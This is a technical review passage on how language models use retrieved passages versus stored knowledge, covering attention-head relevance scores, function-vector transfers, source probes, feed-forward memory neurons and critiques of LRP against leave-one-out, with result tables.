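### Task heads and retrieval heads

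To separate the two functions, Kahardipraja and colleagues looked at which tokens each head was reading when it contributed to the answer. Every attention weight links a position that the head reads from to a position that it writes to, and AttnLRP gives the weight its own relevance. For each token j, they added up the positive relevance over all positions i that the head writes to:

ρ(h, j) = sum over positions i of max(relevance of the weight from i to j, 0)

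A head's task score is the sum of ρ over the tokens of the question, and its retrieval score is the sum of ρ over the tokens of the planted answer in the passage. In the Tyson prompt, a head whose relevance comes mostly through "worked" would rank high as a task head, and one whose relevance comes through "firefighter" would rank high as a retrieval head. Most of the later experiments used the 40 highest-ranking heads of each kind. CP-LRP could not produce these scores because it assigns no relevance to attention weights.

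In Llama, most task heads and retrieval heads also had high difference scores, as one would expect if they are types of in-context head. In the other models, many task heads had only moderate difference scores, and some of Gemma's leaned towards the parametric side. This is not very surprising, since the model has to read the question whether or not there is a passage, but it makes "task head" a separate label from "in-context head" rather than a subdivision of it.

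In all three models, in-context heads are concentrated in the middle layers and parametric heads in the early and late layers. Relevance on the question grows through the early layers and peaks in the middle, while relevance on the planted answer peaks later. Kahardipraja and colleagues propose that early parametric heads add stored knowledge about the names in the prompt, middle heads interpret the request, and late heads bring in the answer from the passage or from memory.

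*AttnComp* (2025) supports one part of this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and an earlier version of Mistral, certain middle-layer heads gave noticeably more attention than other heads to the evidence relevant to a question. The paper measured attention to the evidence rather than relevance for a particular answer, so it can't confirm the proposed order of steps.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

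Ablation shows that the model depends on a group of heads but reveals little about what those heads contribute. To study their contribution, Kahardipraja and colleagues recorded the output vectors of chosen heads on one prompt and inserted them into the same heads on another prompt that would not normally produce them. A vector that triggers its original function when moved this way is called a function vector.

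The test prompts were short biographies of 4,255 notable people. Llama wrote each one from the person's date of birth, birthplace, place of education and occupation in the database Wikidata. The table gives recall in percent for the chosen heads and for random heads treated the same way. Retrieval heads had a different test, described below.

| | Task heads | Random | Parametric heads | Random | Retrieval heads | Random |
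|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 94.75 | 18.00 | 38.84 | 6.68 | 93.45 | 15.94 |
| Mistral | 88.50 | 9.50 | 44.04 | 12.95 | 97.03 | 8.56 |
| Gemma | 88.00 | 7.50 | 34.77 | 6.79 | 87.36 | 3.89 |

The researchers placed a question such as "At which institution was he educated?" after one biography and recorded the task heads' outputs at the last token. They then gave the model a different biography with no question and inserted those outputs at its last token and at each new token the model wrote. Given the biography of Tim Berners-Lee, Llama answered "The Queen's College". The answer came from the new biography, so the outputs must have carried the request and not the first person's details.

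The inserted vectors were two to three times their natural size. Smaller ones often failed to change the output, and much larger ones made the text incoherent, so a head's normal contribution is weaker than these results might suggest. The random baseline is also partly an artefact, because a model given no question sometimes repeats the biography, including the fact being tested.

When the researchers used only the task heads that were also in-context heads, average recall fell to 85% for Llama, 69% for Mistral and 58% for Gemma. So heads without the in-context label did a good part of the question processing, especially in Gemma.

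The same approach worked for translation. The researchers chose the 15 heads with the most relevance on the instruction "Translate into German" and used their outputs to make the models translate European Parliament text into French. When translating from Spanish, Llama reached a BLEU score of 31.5, compared with 33.2 for a written instruction and 1.0 for random heads. Mistral scored 18.2, compared with 29.2 for the written instruction. The researchers conclude that the vectors encode translation in general rather than translation into a particular language. But the input was only a sentence followed by an arrow, and they do not explain what led the models to write French. Gemma's output was too irregular to score.

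For the parametric heads, the first prompt was the beginning of a sentence about a person, such as "John Backus was born in", without any biography. The researchers recorded the outputs of 50 of these heads and inserted them into a question about someone else. Asked for the occupation of Helena Bonham Carter, an actress, Llama answered "computer scientist", which is correct for Backus. Neither prompt contained "computer scientist", so the knowledge came from the weights.

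The sentence about Backus was about his birthplace, but the question was about an occupation. The inserted vectors may have held several facts about Backus, or just enough to identify him, with later layers supplying his occupation in response to the question. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also doesn't show that the heads store facts, since a head may only copy information that earlier feed-forward layers added at the position of the name. The term "parametric head" is therefore safest as a name for a head that passes on stored facts, whether or not it stores them itself.

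Recall for parametric heads, at 35% to 44%, is far above the random baseline but much lower than for the other types of head. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspect that different parametric heads handle different kinds of knowledge, so a fixed group of 50 misses some of them. In a follow-up where the opening sentence and the question concerned the same attribute, increasing the number of heads from 50 to 100 raised Llama's recall of birth dates from 13% to 37%, but its recall of occupations only from 69% to 75%. This fits their explanation. Occupations may also be easier because many notable people share the same few, but the random baseline is not broken down by attribute, so it can't be used to check this.

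For retrieval heads, the researchers changed the attention weights instead of moving outputs. They inserted the title of a famous poem at a random place in a biography and asked no question. In one text, for instance, Jimmy Wales was born in the city of "The Road Not Taken Huntsville". When they forced the heads to attend to the title, the models usually wrote it out.

The intervention adds 5 to a head's attention logit for each token of the title, then multiplies the result by 1,000. If three tokens have logits of −7, 1 and −2, they end at −2,000, 6,000 and 3,000, and after the softmax the second token has essentially all the weight. As long as at least one title token is above zero after the addition, the head attends to whichever title token has the highest logit and gives almost no weight to anything outside the title. The high recall therefore shows that these heads copy what they attend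 to, and the low baseline shows that most heads do not. The high recall does not show that retrieval heads would find the right part of a passage unaided.

Research on few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, has found a related division. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared heads that encode the task with induction heads, which find and copy earlier tokens, in 12 language models. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the heads that encode the task, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Learning from examples differs from reading a passage, and nobody has shown that the same heads do both. But if the balance between the two kinds of head shifts with model size, the proportions found in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters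 may not hold for much larger ones.

### A probe for the source of a token

Kahardipraja and colleagues then tried to use the retrieval heads to label a single answer token as contextual or parametric. Their probe takes each retrieval head's output at the last position and scores how strongly it promotes the token, using the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. It then multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

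Both training and testing used counterfactual passages from NQ-Swap. A prompt counted only if the planted answer and the true answer were both among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The planted answer served as an example of a contextual token and the true answer as an example of a parametric one. In the Tyson case, the probe should score "firefighter" higher than "boxer" for the same prompt.

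| | AUC, contextual or parametric | Right token located by the probe | Right token located by AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma | 94% | 84% | 96% |

These AUCs are higher than the detectors of unsupported answers managed on RAGTruth, but the task is easier and the labels mean something else.

Because the passage contains the planted answer and usually not the true one, a program that searched the passage for each token would get most of the examples right without looking at the model. The probe has the advantage of reading the model's activity, but the published results don't compare it with a text search. They also don't include cases in which the passage and the model's memory agree, where a text search would be useless and the wording doesn't provide a label.

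The filter also makes the task easier by keeping only prompts where both answers are candidates. It drops those where the model had no stored answer or gave the passage no weight. Each prompt contributes both tokens, regardless of which one the model would have written. A high score therefore means that the retrieval heads promoted a token, but the final choice may have depended on other components.

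In one published example, the question is where the llama originates from, and the relevant name in the accompanying text is Meta, the company behind the Llama models. The probe labels "Meta" as contextual and both "South America" and "Africa" as parametric. Llamas come from South America, so "Africa" is not a stored fact in any useful sense. In practice, the parametric label covers whatever the retrieval heads did not promote, including guesses.

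The last two columns of the table are about finding the answer within the passage. The probe combines the attention weights of the retrieval heads and picks the token with the highest total. AttnLRP picks the token with the most relevance in an ordinary heatmap. AttnLRP was more accurate for all three models and needs no training. However, it requires a backward pass, while the probe reuses the attention weights from the forward pass.

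This comparison includes only planted answers, so AttnLRP's 96% to 99% accuracy is for finding the source when the answer is already known to come from the passage.

### Two prompts that differ in more than the source

The difference score relies on the open-book and closed-book prompts differing mainly in where the answer comes from. They also differ in length and in the answer being explained, and either difference could affect a head's score.

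An open-book prompt may have 150 tokens and its closed-book version only 15. The score sets negative relevance values to zero and sums the rest over all positions, so an extra position can raise the total but never lower it. If a head receives +0.4 in one entry and −0.4 in another at some position in the passage, its net contribution there is zero, but its open-book score still rises by 0.4. A head that is merely active on long texts could therefore be mistaken for an in-context head.

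The target matters because relevance has the same units as the logit. Suppose the logit of "firefighter" is 24 with the passage, and the logit of "boxer" is 16 without it. A head whose score is 5% of the logit in both cases scores 1.2 with the passage and 0.8 without it, a difference of +0.4, even though its share did not change. This difference is largest for heads with large scores. Dividing each score by the total positive relevance of all heads would largely remove this effect, but the published formula uses the raw scores.

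A better control for length would be a third kind of prompt, with an irrelevant passage of the same length and an answer that must still come from memory. Heads that respond to long texts would then score about the same with either passage. Without that control, the ablations are the main evidence that the heads were not selected only because of prompt length, since removing such heads would be unlikely to double a model's recall of the true answer. This evidence supports the groups as a whole, particularly the first 20 in-context heads, but not every head among the 100.

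Dropping negative relevance can also hide heads that suppress an answer in a conflict. Some heads may help the planted answer by suppressing the stored one, and others may work against the planted answer. Since the backward pass starts from a single answer's logit, a head that lowers the logit of "firefighter" gets little or no credit. Kahardipraja and colleagues kept only positive relevance because it separated the two groups more clearly. This makes the heads easier to sort, but it doesn't make the scores a more complete account of the conflict. To find the opposing heads, one could run the same analysis on the negative part, or start the backward pass from the difference between the two logits, as Arras and colleagues did in their grammar test.

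### Heads that change from token to token

Each list of heads is based on averages over thousands of prompts, but a model writes its answer one token at a time. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked which heads were copying at each step. They hid a short statement in a long document and asked the model to reproduce it. They counted a head as a retrieval head at a given step if the token it attended to most was inside the hidden statement and matched the token the model wrote.

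In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met this definition at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at least once. The set changed quickly. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.28 between consecutive steps, and 0.35 between the set at each step and a fixed list of the 20 heads that copied most often.

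Removing the heads that were copying at each step caused far more errors than removing the same number of heads from the fixed list or at random. Removing 20 of the active heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. Other heads then became active, including several from the fixed list, but they couldn't make up for the loss. A small network could predict the active heads from the model's final hidden vector with an F1 of 0.83, so the changes in active heads were not random.

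These findings seem to count against the fixed lists of Kahardipraja and colleagues, though perhaps less than Lin and colleagues suggest. When Lin and colleagues lengthened their fixed list to 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.12, which they took to mean that even a long list misses most of the active heads. But 13 active heads can't have an overlap of more than 0.13 with a list of 100, so an average of 0.12 implies that about 12 of the 13 were on the list. The active heads apparently do rotate within a fixed pool, but the pool is much larger than 20.

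A list of 100 in-context heads could therefore include most of the heads that matter for a given answer, though many of the listed heads would be inactive at any one time. The probe's list of 40 retrieval heads is more likely to omit some that matter. But Lin and colleagues selected heads by attention, and heads ranked by relevance may show a different pattern.

AttnLRP does not require a fixed list of heads. A backward pass from a single answer token gives every head a relevance score for that token, without any averaging. Kahardipraja and colleagues averaged the scores to find heads with a stable function, and a fixed list also takes less computation to use afterwards. One could examine a single answer by comparing its head scores with the averages, but they did not test whether single-answer scores are reliable enough for that.

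## Relevance by layer, and memory in the feed-forward layers

In-context heads and parametric heads lie mostly in different layers, which suggests that a model interprets the question before it brings in the answer. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used AttnLRP to measure this order more directly. The researchers gave models an English passage and a question in another language, such as German. The correct answer was always a phrase from the passage, so the model only had to find and copy it.

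### Major relevance depth

Every token position has its own vector at every layer, and AttnLRP assigns a relevance to each of these vectors. Write r(x, i) for the relevance of token x at layer i. The token's major relevance depth is the lowest layer n at which the running total, counted from the bottom of the network, reaches 95% of the whole:

r(x, 1) + … + r(x, n) ≥ 0.95 · [r(x, 1) + … + r(x, N)]

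N is one less than the number of layers, so it is 31 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The backward pass starts at the end of the prompt, in the top layer, and relevance can reach a passage token only through a head that reads from it. Suppose "firefighter" has a relevance of 1 at each of layers 1 to 20 and none above, because no later head reads it. Its depth is 19, because layers 1 to 19 hold 95% of the total. If every amount were ten times larger, the depth would still be 19. The measure therefore shows roughly when the model stops reading a token, but not how much the token mattered. A weak late reading can also raise the depth considerably. With a relevance of 1 at layers 1 to 10 and only 0.1 at layers 11 to 20, the depth is 15.

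For each part of the prompt, Gao and colleagues took the greatest depth among its tokens and averaged the result over many test items. They tested the accuracy of more than 40 models in 12 languages, but measured depth only in Llama models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In all of these, the question's depth was clearly lower than the passage's. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the question's depth was about 0.4 of the way up the network (roughly layer 12) and the passage's was about 0.7 (roughly layer 22). The pattern was weaker in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest of the models.

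However, taking the greatest depth favours the longer part of the prompt. A passage has many more tokens than a question, so its maximum would tend to be higher even if the two kinds of token behaved alike. Another measurement makes it less likely that length explains the whole gap. Gao and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for the same item with the question in English and in another language. The question's vectors were most alike about a third of the way up the model, and the vectors at the last position of the prompt became alike from about halfway. This would be expected if the model first converts the question into a form that doesn't depend on the language and then searches for the answer.

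In *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a compatible order from attention weights in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. Attention between the answer in the passage and the end of the prompt began to rise about a quarter of the way up the layers and fell over the last quarter. They attribute the decline to competition from stored knowledge, mainly because a gradient-based measure of the same connection did not fall. This evidence is indirect, since neither is a direct measure of memory.

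Gao and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, post-training raised the average F1 on non-English questions from 49.0 to 72.1, but F1 on English questions rose only from 76.0 to 77.9. They write in their abstract that the answer-retrieval phase forms in post-training, but the difference in depth was already present in the base model. Post-training mainly affected the last few layers, where the base model's vectors for different languages had diverged just before the answer.

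A stored fact has no token position of its own, so relevance can't be traced to it layer by layer as it can to retrieved context. Looking for memory instead means scoring the components that might supply the fact. The head rankings of Kahardipraja and colleagues leave out the feed-forward layers, where many earlier studies located stored facts.

### What the cold neuron stores

AttnLRP can also score feed-forward neurons. In the "Arctic" demonstration on Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues used it to identify a neuron that responds to cold. After the first three layers, the neurons most relevant to that answer were mostly in the middle of the network.

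To find out what the cold neuron responds to, they searched summaries of Wikipedia articles for the sentences that activated it most. They then ran a second backward pass from the neuron's activation, which showed which words in those sentences had triggered it. To see how the neuron affects the model's output, they multiplied the vector it adds to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the logits. The neuron raised the logits of "skiing" and "Rudolph" as well as "freezing" and "Arctic".

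This list looks more like a topic than a fact. Nothing in it is specific to ice bears, and the neuron would presumably be equally useful in sentences about penguins or ski resorts. Some earlier component must have connected the animal with cold places. The intervention that made the model place ice bears in a candy store fits this reading, because the answer changed topic instead of naming another habitat.

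A passage about the Arctic could activate the same neuron, so high relevance on that neuron could mean that the answer came from the passage, from memory or from both.

### Why component scores do not add up to a whole

Relevance passes through components in successive layers, so adding it up across layers counts the same relevance more than once. The totals for the feed-forward layers and the attention heads are therefore not shares of a whole, and their ratio cannot be read as memory against context.

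Suppose a two-layer model gives "Arctic" a logit of 10. The first feed-forward layer adds information about cold places at the position of the animal's name and at the last position. In the second layer, an attention head copies information from the name to the last position. The final vector is the sum of the head's output, which contributes 6 to the logit, the feed-forward layer's output at the last position, which contributes 3, and the starting embedding, which contributes 1.

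The backward pass gives the head its 6 units and then divides them among the sources of the head's input. Suppose 5 go to what the feed-forward layer wrote at the name and 1 goes to the embedding there. The feed-forward layer then has 3 + 5 = 8 units. It passes all of them down to the embeddings, which end up with 1 + 1 + 8 = 10.

| | Term in the final sum | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Head, second layer | 6 | 6 |
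| Feed-forward layer, first layer | 3 | 8 |
| Starting embeddings | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 24 |

Relevance is conserved at every level of the network. Just above the first layer, for example, the feed-forward output carries 8 units and the embeddings carry the 2 that bypass it. But the column of relevances adds up to 24 because it combines different levels. Even without the embeddings, the head and the feed-forward layer would have shares of 60% and 80%, which add up to more than 100%.

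The terms of the final sum add up to the logit, but the head's term includes 5 units of content that the feed-forward layer supplied. If we equated feed-forward layers with memory, this method would give memory a 30% share, although 80% of the logit passed through the feed-forward layer.

Adding up component scores also counts the same relevance at every step, so longer routes get larger totals. Suppose one head brings 4 units of relevance from a passage, while 4 units from a stored fact pass through two feed-forward layers and a head. The two sources contribute equally, but the component scores add up to 4 for the passage and 12 for the stored fact. Kahardipraja and colleagues ranked heads one at a time, so their lists don't have this problem, but a single total for "all in-context heads" or "all feed-forward layers" would. Major relevance depth also counts the same relevance repeatedly,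 but this does less harm because the measure uses the total only to find a layer.

### Separate scores for context and memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) gives each attention head a context score and each feed-forward layer a memory score. It does not use relevance propagation, and the scores are not shares of a total.

A head's context score for an answer token is the similarity between the model's final-layer vector at the answer position and the average final-layer vector of the 10% of passage tokens to which the head attends most. A feed-forward layer's memory score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities computed from the residual stream just before and just after the layer. This divergence is zero if the layer leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as the two distributions differ more. Both scores are then averaged over the whole answer.

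On RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score for supported answers than for unsupported ones. These results are not independent, because the scores all use the same final-layer vectors and differ only in which passage tokens each head selects. If unsupported answers resemble the passage less, nearly every head will give them a lower average score, whatever its function in the model.

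The later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores for unsupported answers. As with TPA's feed-forward share, these scores may partly reflect information that attention heads have brought from the passage. The scores also don't show which answer a layer promotes, so a layer that promotes "firefighter" can score as high as one that promotes "boxer".

Sun and colleagues backed up the correlations with interventions on supported answers. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the outputs of five later feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of the supported answers more than the same changes to nearby heads or layers did. The nearby components are a useful control, but a tenfold increase is far outside a layer's normal range.

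They also removed whole feed-forward layers from Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and measured the model's bias towards stored answers with an index from earlier work, in which higher values mean more bias.

| | No layer removed | Layer 1 removed | Layer 16 removed | Layer 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44% | 1.33% | −1.61% | 0.52% |
| SQuAD | 5.10% | 3.30% | 2.18% | 1.24% |
| Natural Questions | 4.45% | not computable | 2.16% | 2.55% |

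The middle and last layers had more effect than the first, which fits the idea that later layers add stored knowledge. But the bias was small to begin with, so the test could show only a small difference.

In another of their checks, on selected unsupported answers, GPT-4o judged that the part of the passage with the most attention contained information from a correct answer in 65% of cases. The model had often attended to the right text without using it, which matters for anyone reading a heatmap.

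ReDeEP detects unsupported answers. It adds up the memory scores of selected feed-forward layers and subtracts the context scores of selected attention heads, with fitted weights. A second version works with chunks of text. The table gives AUCs.

| Answers | Best rival tested | ReDeEP, by token | ReDeEP, by chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
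| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.795 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.842 |

The token-level version performs about as well as the best competing methods. The large gains on Dolly come from the chunk-level version, which computes its context score with a separate embedding model that compares pieces of text. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a better comparison of the answer with the passage rather than a better measure of what the model used.

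### Switching off eight feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, went further and switched off the feed-forward layers that seemed to make the model ignore the passage. They measured the proportion of neurons with a positive activation in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that it was higher for "unfaithful" answers than for "faithful" ones in layers 20 to 29.

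Huang and colleagues asked each question several times without a passage, kept the most common answer, and labelled it unfaithful if it conflicted with an accurate passage. Both groups therefore consist of answers from memory, and the unfaithful ones are those where memory was wrong. The difference in activation may partly reflect whether the memory was right, rather than whether the answer came from memory or context.

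The method sets the activations of the eight layers with the largest gap to zero and then trains a small added module to favor the passage. The test questions came from six datasets, and the model's stored answer to each question was wrong. Context recall is the share of replies that match the passage, and memory recall is the share that match the stored answer. The table gives averages over the six datasets, in percent.

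| | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Eight selected layers off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Training, selected layers off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, random feed-forward layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Training, attention off instead | 68.4 | 6.8 |

Without any training, switching off the selected layers removed over two-fifths of the replies from memory and raised context recall by 5 points. This is fairly strong evidence that these layers help make the model answer from memory rather than from context. The evidence that they play a special role is weaker, because once the model had been trained, switching them off lowered memory recall by only another 0.8 points, and switching off attention instead gave results within about a point of theirs on both measures.

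The layers also do more than supply memory. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text a lower probability. With the passage present, turning the layers off raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 7.4 to 46.9. Without the passage, it rose from 28.4 to 261.9, but this is weak evidence of lost facts because the model's stored answers to the test questions were already wrong. The added training lowered the perplexity with the passage to 1.6, so the module apparently made up for much of the loss.

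### Neurons for one source or the other

A whole feed-forward layer is a coarse target, since it has thousands of neurons. Wang and colleagues looked for individual neurons that serve one source. For each neuron, they estimated how often it was active in closed-book prompts and how often with a passage containing the correct answer, and rescaled the two numbers to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

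entropy = −(p_closed · log p_closed + p_open · log p_open)

A neuron that is equally active in both conditions has the maximum entropy, 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while one with a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. They took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, dropped those that were rarely active in either condition, and labelled the rest internal or external depending on which condition activated them. They identified the neurons using Natural Questions and tested them on that dataset and two others. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-3-8B, averaged over the three datasets.

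| | Passage with the correct answer | Noisy passage |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons on | 56.0 | 16.8 |
| Internal neurons off | 49.4 | 13.3 |
| External neurons off | 43.3 | 18.1 |

The results fit the neurons' labels. With a noisy passage, switching off the external neurons helped slightly and switching off the internal ones hurt. With a good passage, the external neurons mattered about twice as much as the internal ones.

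But Wang and colleagues had chosen passages whose answers overlapped little with what the model said from memory, so if the internal neurons supplied only memory, turning them off should have left accuracy unchanged or raised it. Instead, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, and by 4.9 on Qwen-2.5-1.5B. At least some of the "internal" neurons must help the model read passages or write answers. The results also lack a run with random neurons turned off, which would show how much of each drop is general damage, and a closed-book run with the internal neurons turned off, which would most directly test whether they store facts.

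As with the difference score for heads, a neuron that merely responds to long prompts would also count as external.

Another of their experiments suggests that the two sources may be hard to separate inside a feed-forward layer. They measured how much each component raised the logit of the answer given in the passage, first with the correct answer and then with a wrong one in its place. The feed-forward layers contributed noticeably less to the wrong answer, while the attention heads' contribution hardly changed. Part of the feed-forward contribution therefore seems to depend on whether the passage's answer is true, which is information the model could have only from training.

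### What a relevance score for memory would need

Relevance has one advantage over all these scores, because it is calculated for a particular answer and has a sign. If the backward pass started from the stored answer's logit minus the planted answer's, positive relevance on a feed-forward layer would mean that the layer favoured the stored answer. ReDeEP's memory score and ParamMute's count of active neurons measure how active a layer is, but not which answer it favours.

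To give memory a share of the total, the method would also have to count each unit of relevance only once. It could do this by stopping each unit at the first feed-forward layer it reaches in the backward pass. In the two-layer example, this would assign 8 units to the feed-forward layer and 2 to the embeddings, for a total of 10. In a model with 32 layers, however, nearly all the relevance would probably reach a feed-forward layer within a few steps, including relevance for content that came from the passage. The share for "memory" would then be close to 100% whether the model had used the passage or its stored memory.

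Avoiding this would require telling whether a feed-forward layer is retrieving information from its weights or only processing its input. A single backward pass can't show this, because the rules assign no relevance to the weights. It might help to ask the same question with a true passage, a counterfactual one and an irrelevant one of the same length, and look for neurons that support the stored answer in all three cases.

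Those neurons would still need to be tested in an ablation with a more specific prediction than in previous ablations. Switching them off should stop the model from recalling the stored fact in closed-book answering, but not from reading an invented fact in a passage. Switching off an equal number of other neurons in the same layers should impair neither ability.

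## Relevance scores compared with removal and intervention

Ablation tests relevance scores for heads and neurons. The equivalent test for an input token is leave-one-out, which compares the model's output f with and without the token:

leave-one-out score of token i = f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except i)

In a purely linear network, this score equals the token's relevance under the epsilon rule with ε set to zero. If the two also agreed in transformers, one backward pass could replace hundreds of runs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the two often disagreed. It attributes the disagreement to two of AttnLRP's rules, the equal split for products and the rule for the softmax.

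### One function, two explanations

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. Leave-one-out always meets this requirement because it depends only on outputs. Earlier work had shown that LRP can violate it in networks with rectifiers, and You et al. proved that AttnLRP's equal split also violates it.

Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4. One program multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 24 and splits it equally at each multiplication, so the 4 receives 12 and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. Another program multiplies 3 by 4 first, so the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. The two programs give the same output for any three numbers.

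| | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split, all three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The third row follows from Achtibat and colleagues' more general rule, which gives each of N factors 1/N of the relevance. The rule treats the three numbers alike only if the software handles the product as a single step. Leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24 because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. These scores add up to three times the output, so they can't serve as shares of it.

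You et al. then looked for the same effect in a small attention network without a softmax, which they trained on MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Without the softmax, attention is a product of the queries Q, keys K and values V, and a program can compute it as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). The researchers ran both versions with the same weights, and both classified 85% of the digits correctly.

AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave identical scores for both versions, but they correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out. Implementation invariance is therefore not enough to make a method agree with removal.

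A standard attention head does not allow this regrouping, because the softmax comes between the two products. The experiment shows that the rule depends on how the software is written, but it does not show how much error this causes in a model such as Llama.

### Two errors in the softmax

One of the softmax errors is what You and colleagues call structural bias. When all attention logits are equal, the softmax gives every position the same nonzero weight by default, not because of evidence in the input. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even if removing any of them would change almost nothing.

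This criticism fits the older rule that Voita and colleagues used better than it fits AttnLRP, whose bias term absorbs the default part.

The other error comes from linearization. AttnLRP uses the slope of the softmax at the actual input, which describes small changes, whereas removing a token is a large change. You et al. expect the worst errors when the logits are large but similar. Attention then looks evenly spread, and the slope poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

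A small calculation supports this objection. Suppose a head gives equal weight to "firefighter", with a value of 1, and "York", with a value of 0. Its output is then 0.5, and suppose its relevance is also 0.5. If both attention logits are 0, AttnLRP gives neither logit any relevance. If both are 10, the weights and output are the same, but the "firefighter" logit receives +1.25 and the "York" logit −1.25. Removing "firefighter" lowers the output from 0.5 to 0 in both cases.

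### Results on BERT

For a more realistic test, You et al. used 12-layer BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, with single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. They hid one token at a time, measured the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with the relevance scores.

They also ran a removal test like the one Achtibat and colleagues used, comparing the effect of removing the least relevant tokens first with that of removing the most relevant first. Higher scores are better in every column.

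| | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, ordered removal | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, ordered removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on SST, but the two were nearly tied on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because longer reviews contain more overlapping features. They take the SST gap as evidence that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But CP-LRP leaves out both the softmax rule and the equal split between attention weights and values, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

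They also used CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some layers and AttnLRP's in the rest. The table gives correlations with leave-one-out.

| Layers that use CP-LRP's treatment | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, nearly all of the improvement came from the middle and late layers, and changing only layers 7 to 12 worked slightly better than changing all of them. You et al. present this as a general result, but the IMDB correlations don't support it. On IMDB, changing only the last three layers made agreement worse, and the best result (0.30) came from changing the first seven to nine layers. In the ordered removal test on IMDB, however, the late layers did account for most of the gain.

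### Why AttnLRP wins other comparisons

These results seem to contradict those of Achtibat and colleagues, who found that AttnLRP clearly outperformed CP-LRP on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. The two sets of results can both be right because they come from different tests and models.

The SST results show how the choice of test affects the comparison, since both columns use the same model and sentences. CP-LRP was far ahead on correlation with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP was slightly ahead on ordered removal. The correlation compares the size of each score with the effect of removing one word from the intact text. Ordered removal uses only the ranking of the scores, and many of its measurements are taken after most of the words have been removed.

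On IMDB reviews, the method that performed best in ordered removal depended on the model. AttnLRP performed best in Achtibat and colleagues' test with LLaMA 2-7B, but CP-LRP performed best in You and colleagues' test with BERT. BERT lacks the gated layers and routers that produced much of AttnLRP's advantage. The procedures also differed, since You and colleagues removed tokens in blocks of 16.

Gates are only part of the explanation. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordered removal test on three models that classify cells by their active genes. Two were adapted language models that read each cell as a list of gene names.

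| | CP-LRP's attention rule | AttnLRP's attention rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| scGPT, trained on blood cells | 4.948 | 5.140 |

Gemma 2 has gated layers, as Llama does, yet CP-LRP's attention rule did better on it. The differences are modest, and reading gene lists is a very different task from answering questions. Still, the researchers tested both rules on each model and used the better one, which few studies of retrieved context have done.

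### What leave-one-out misses
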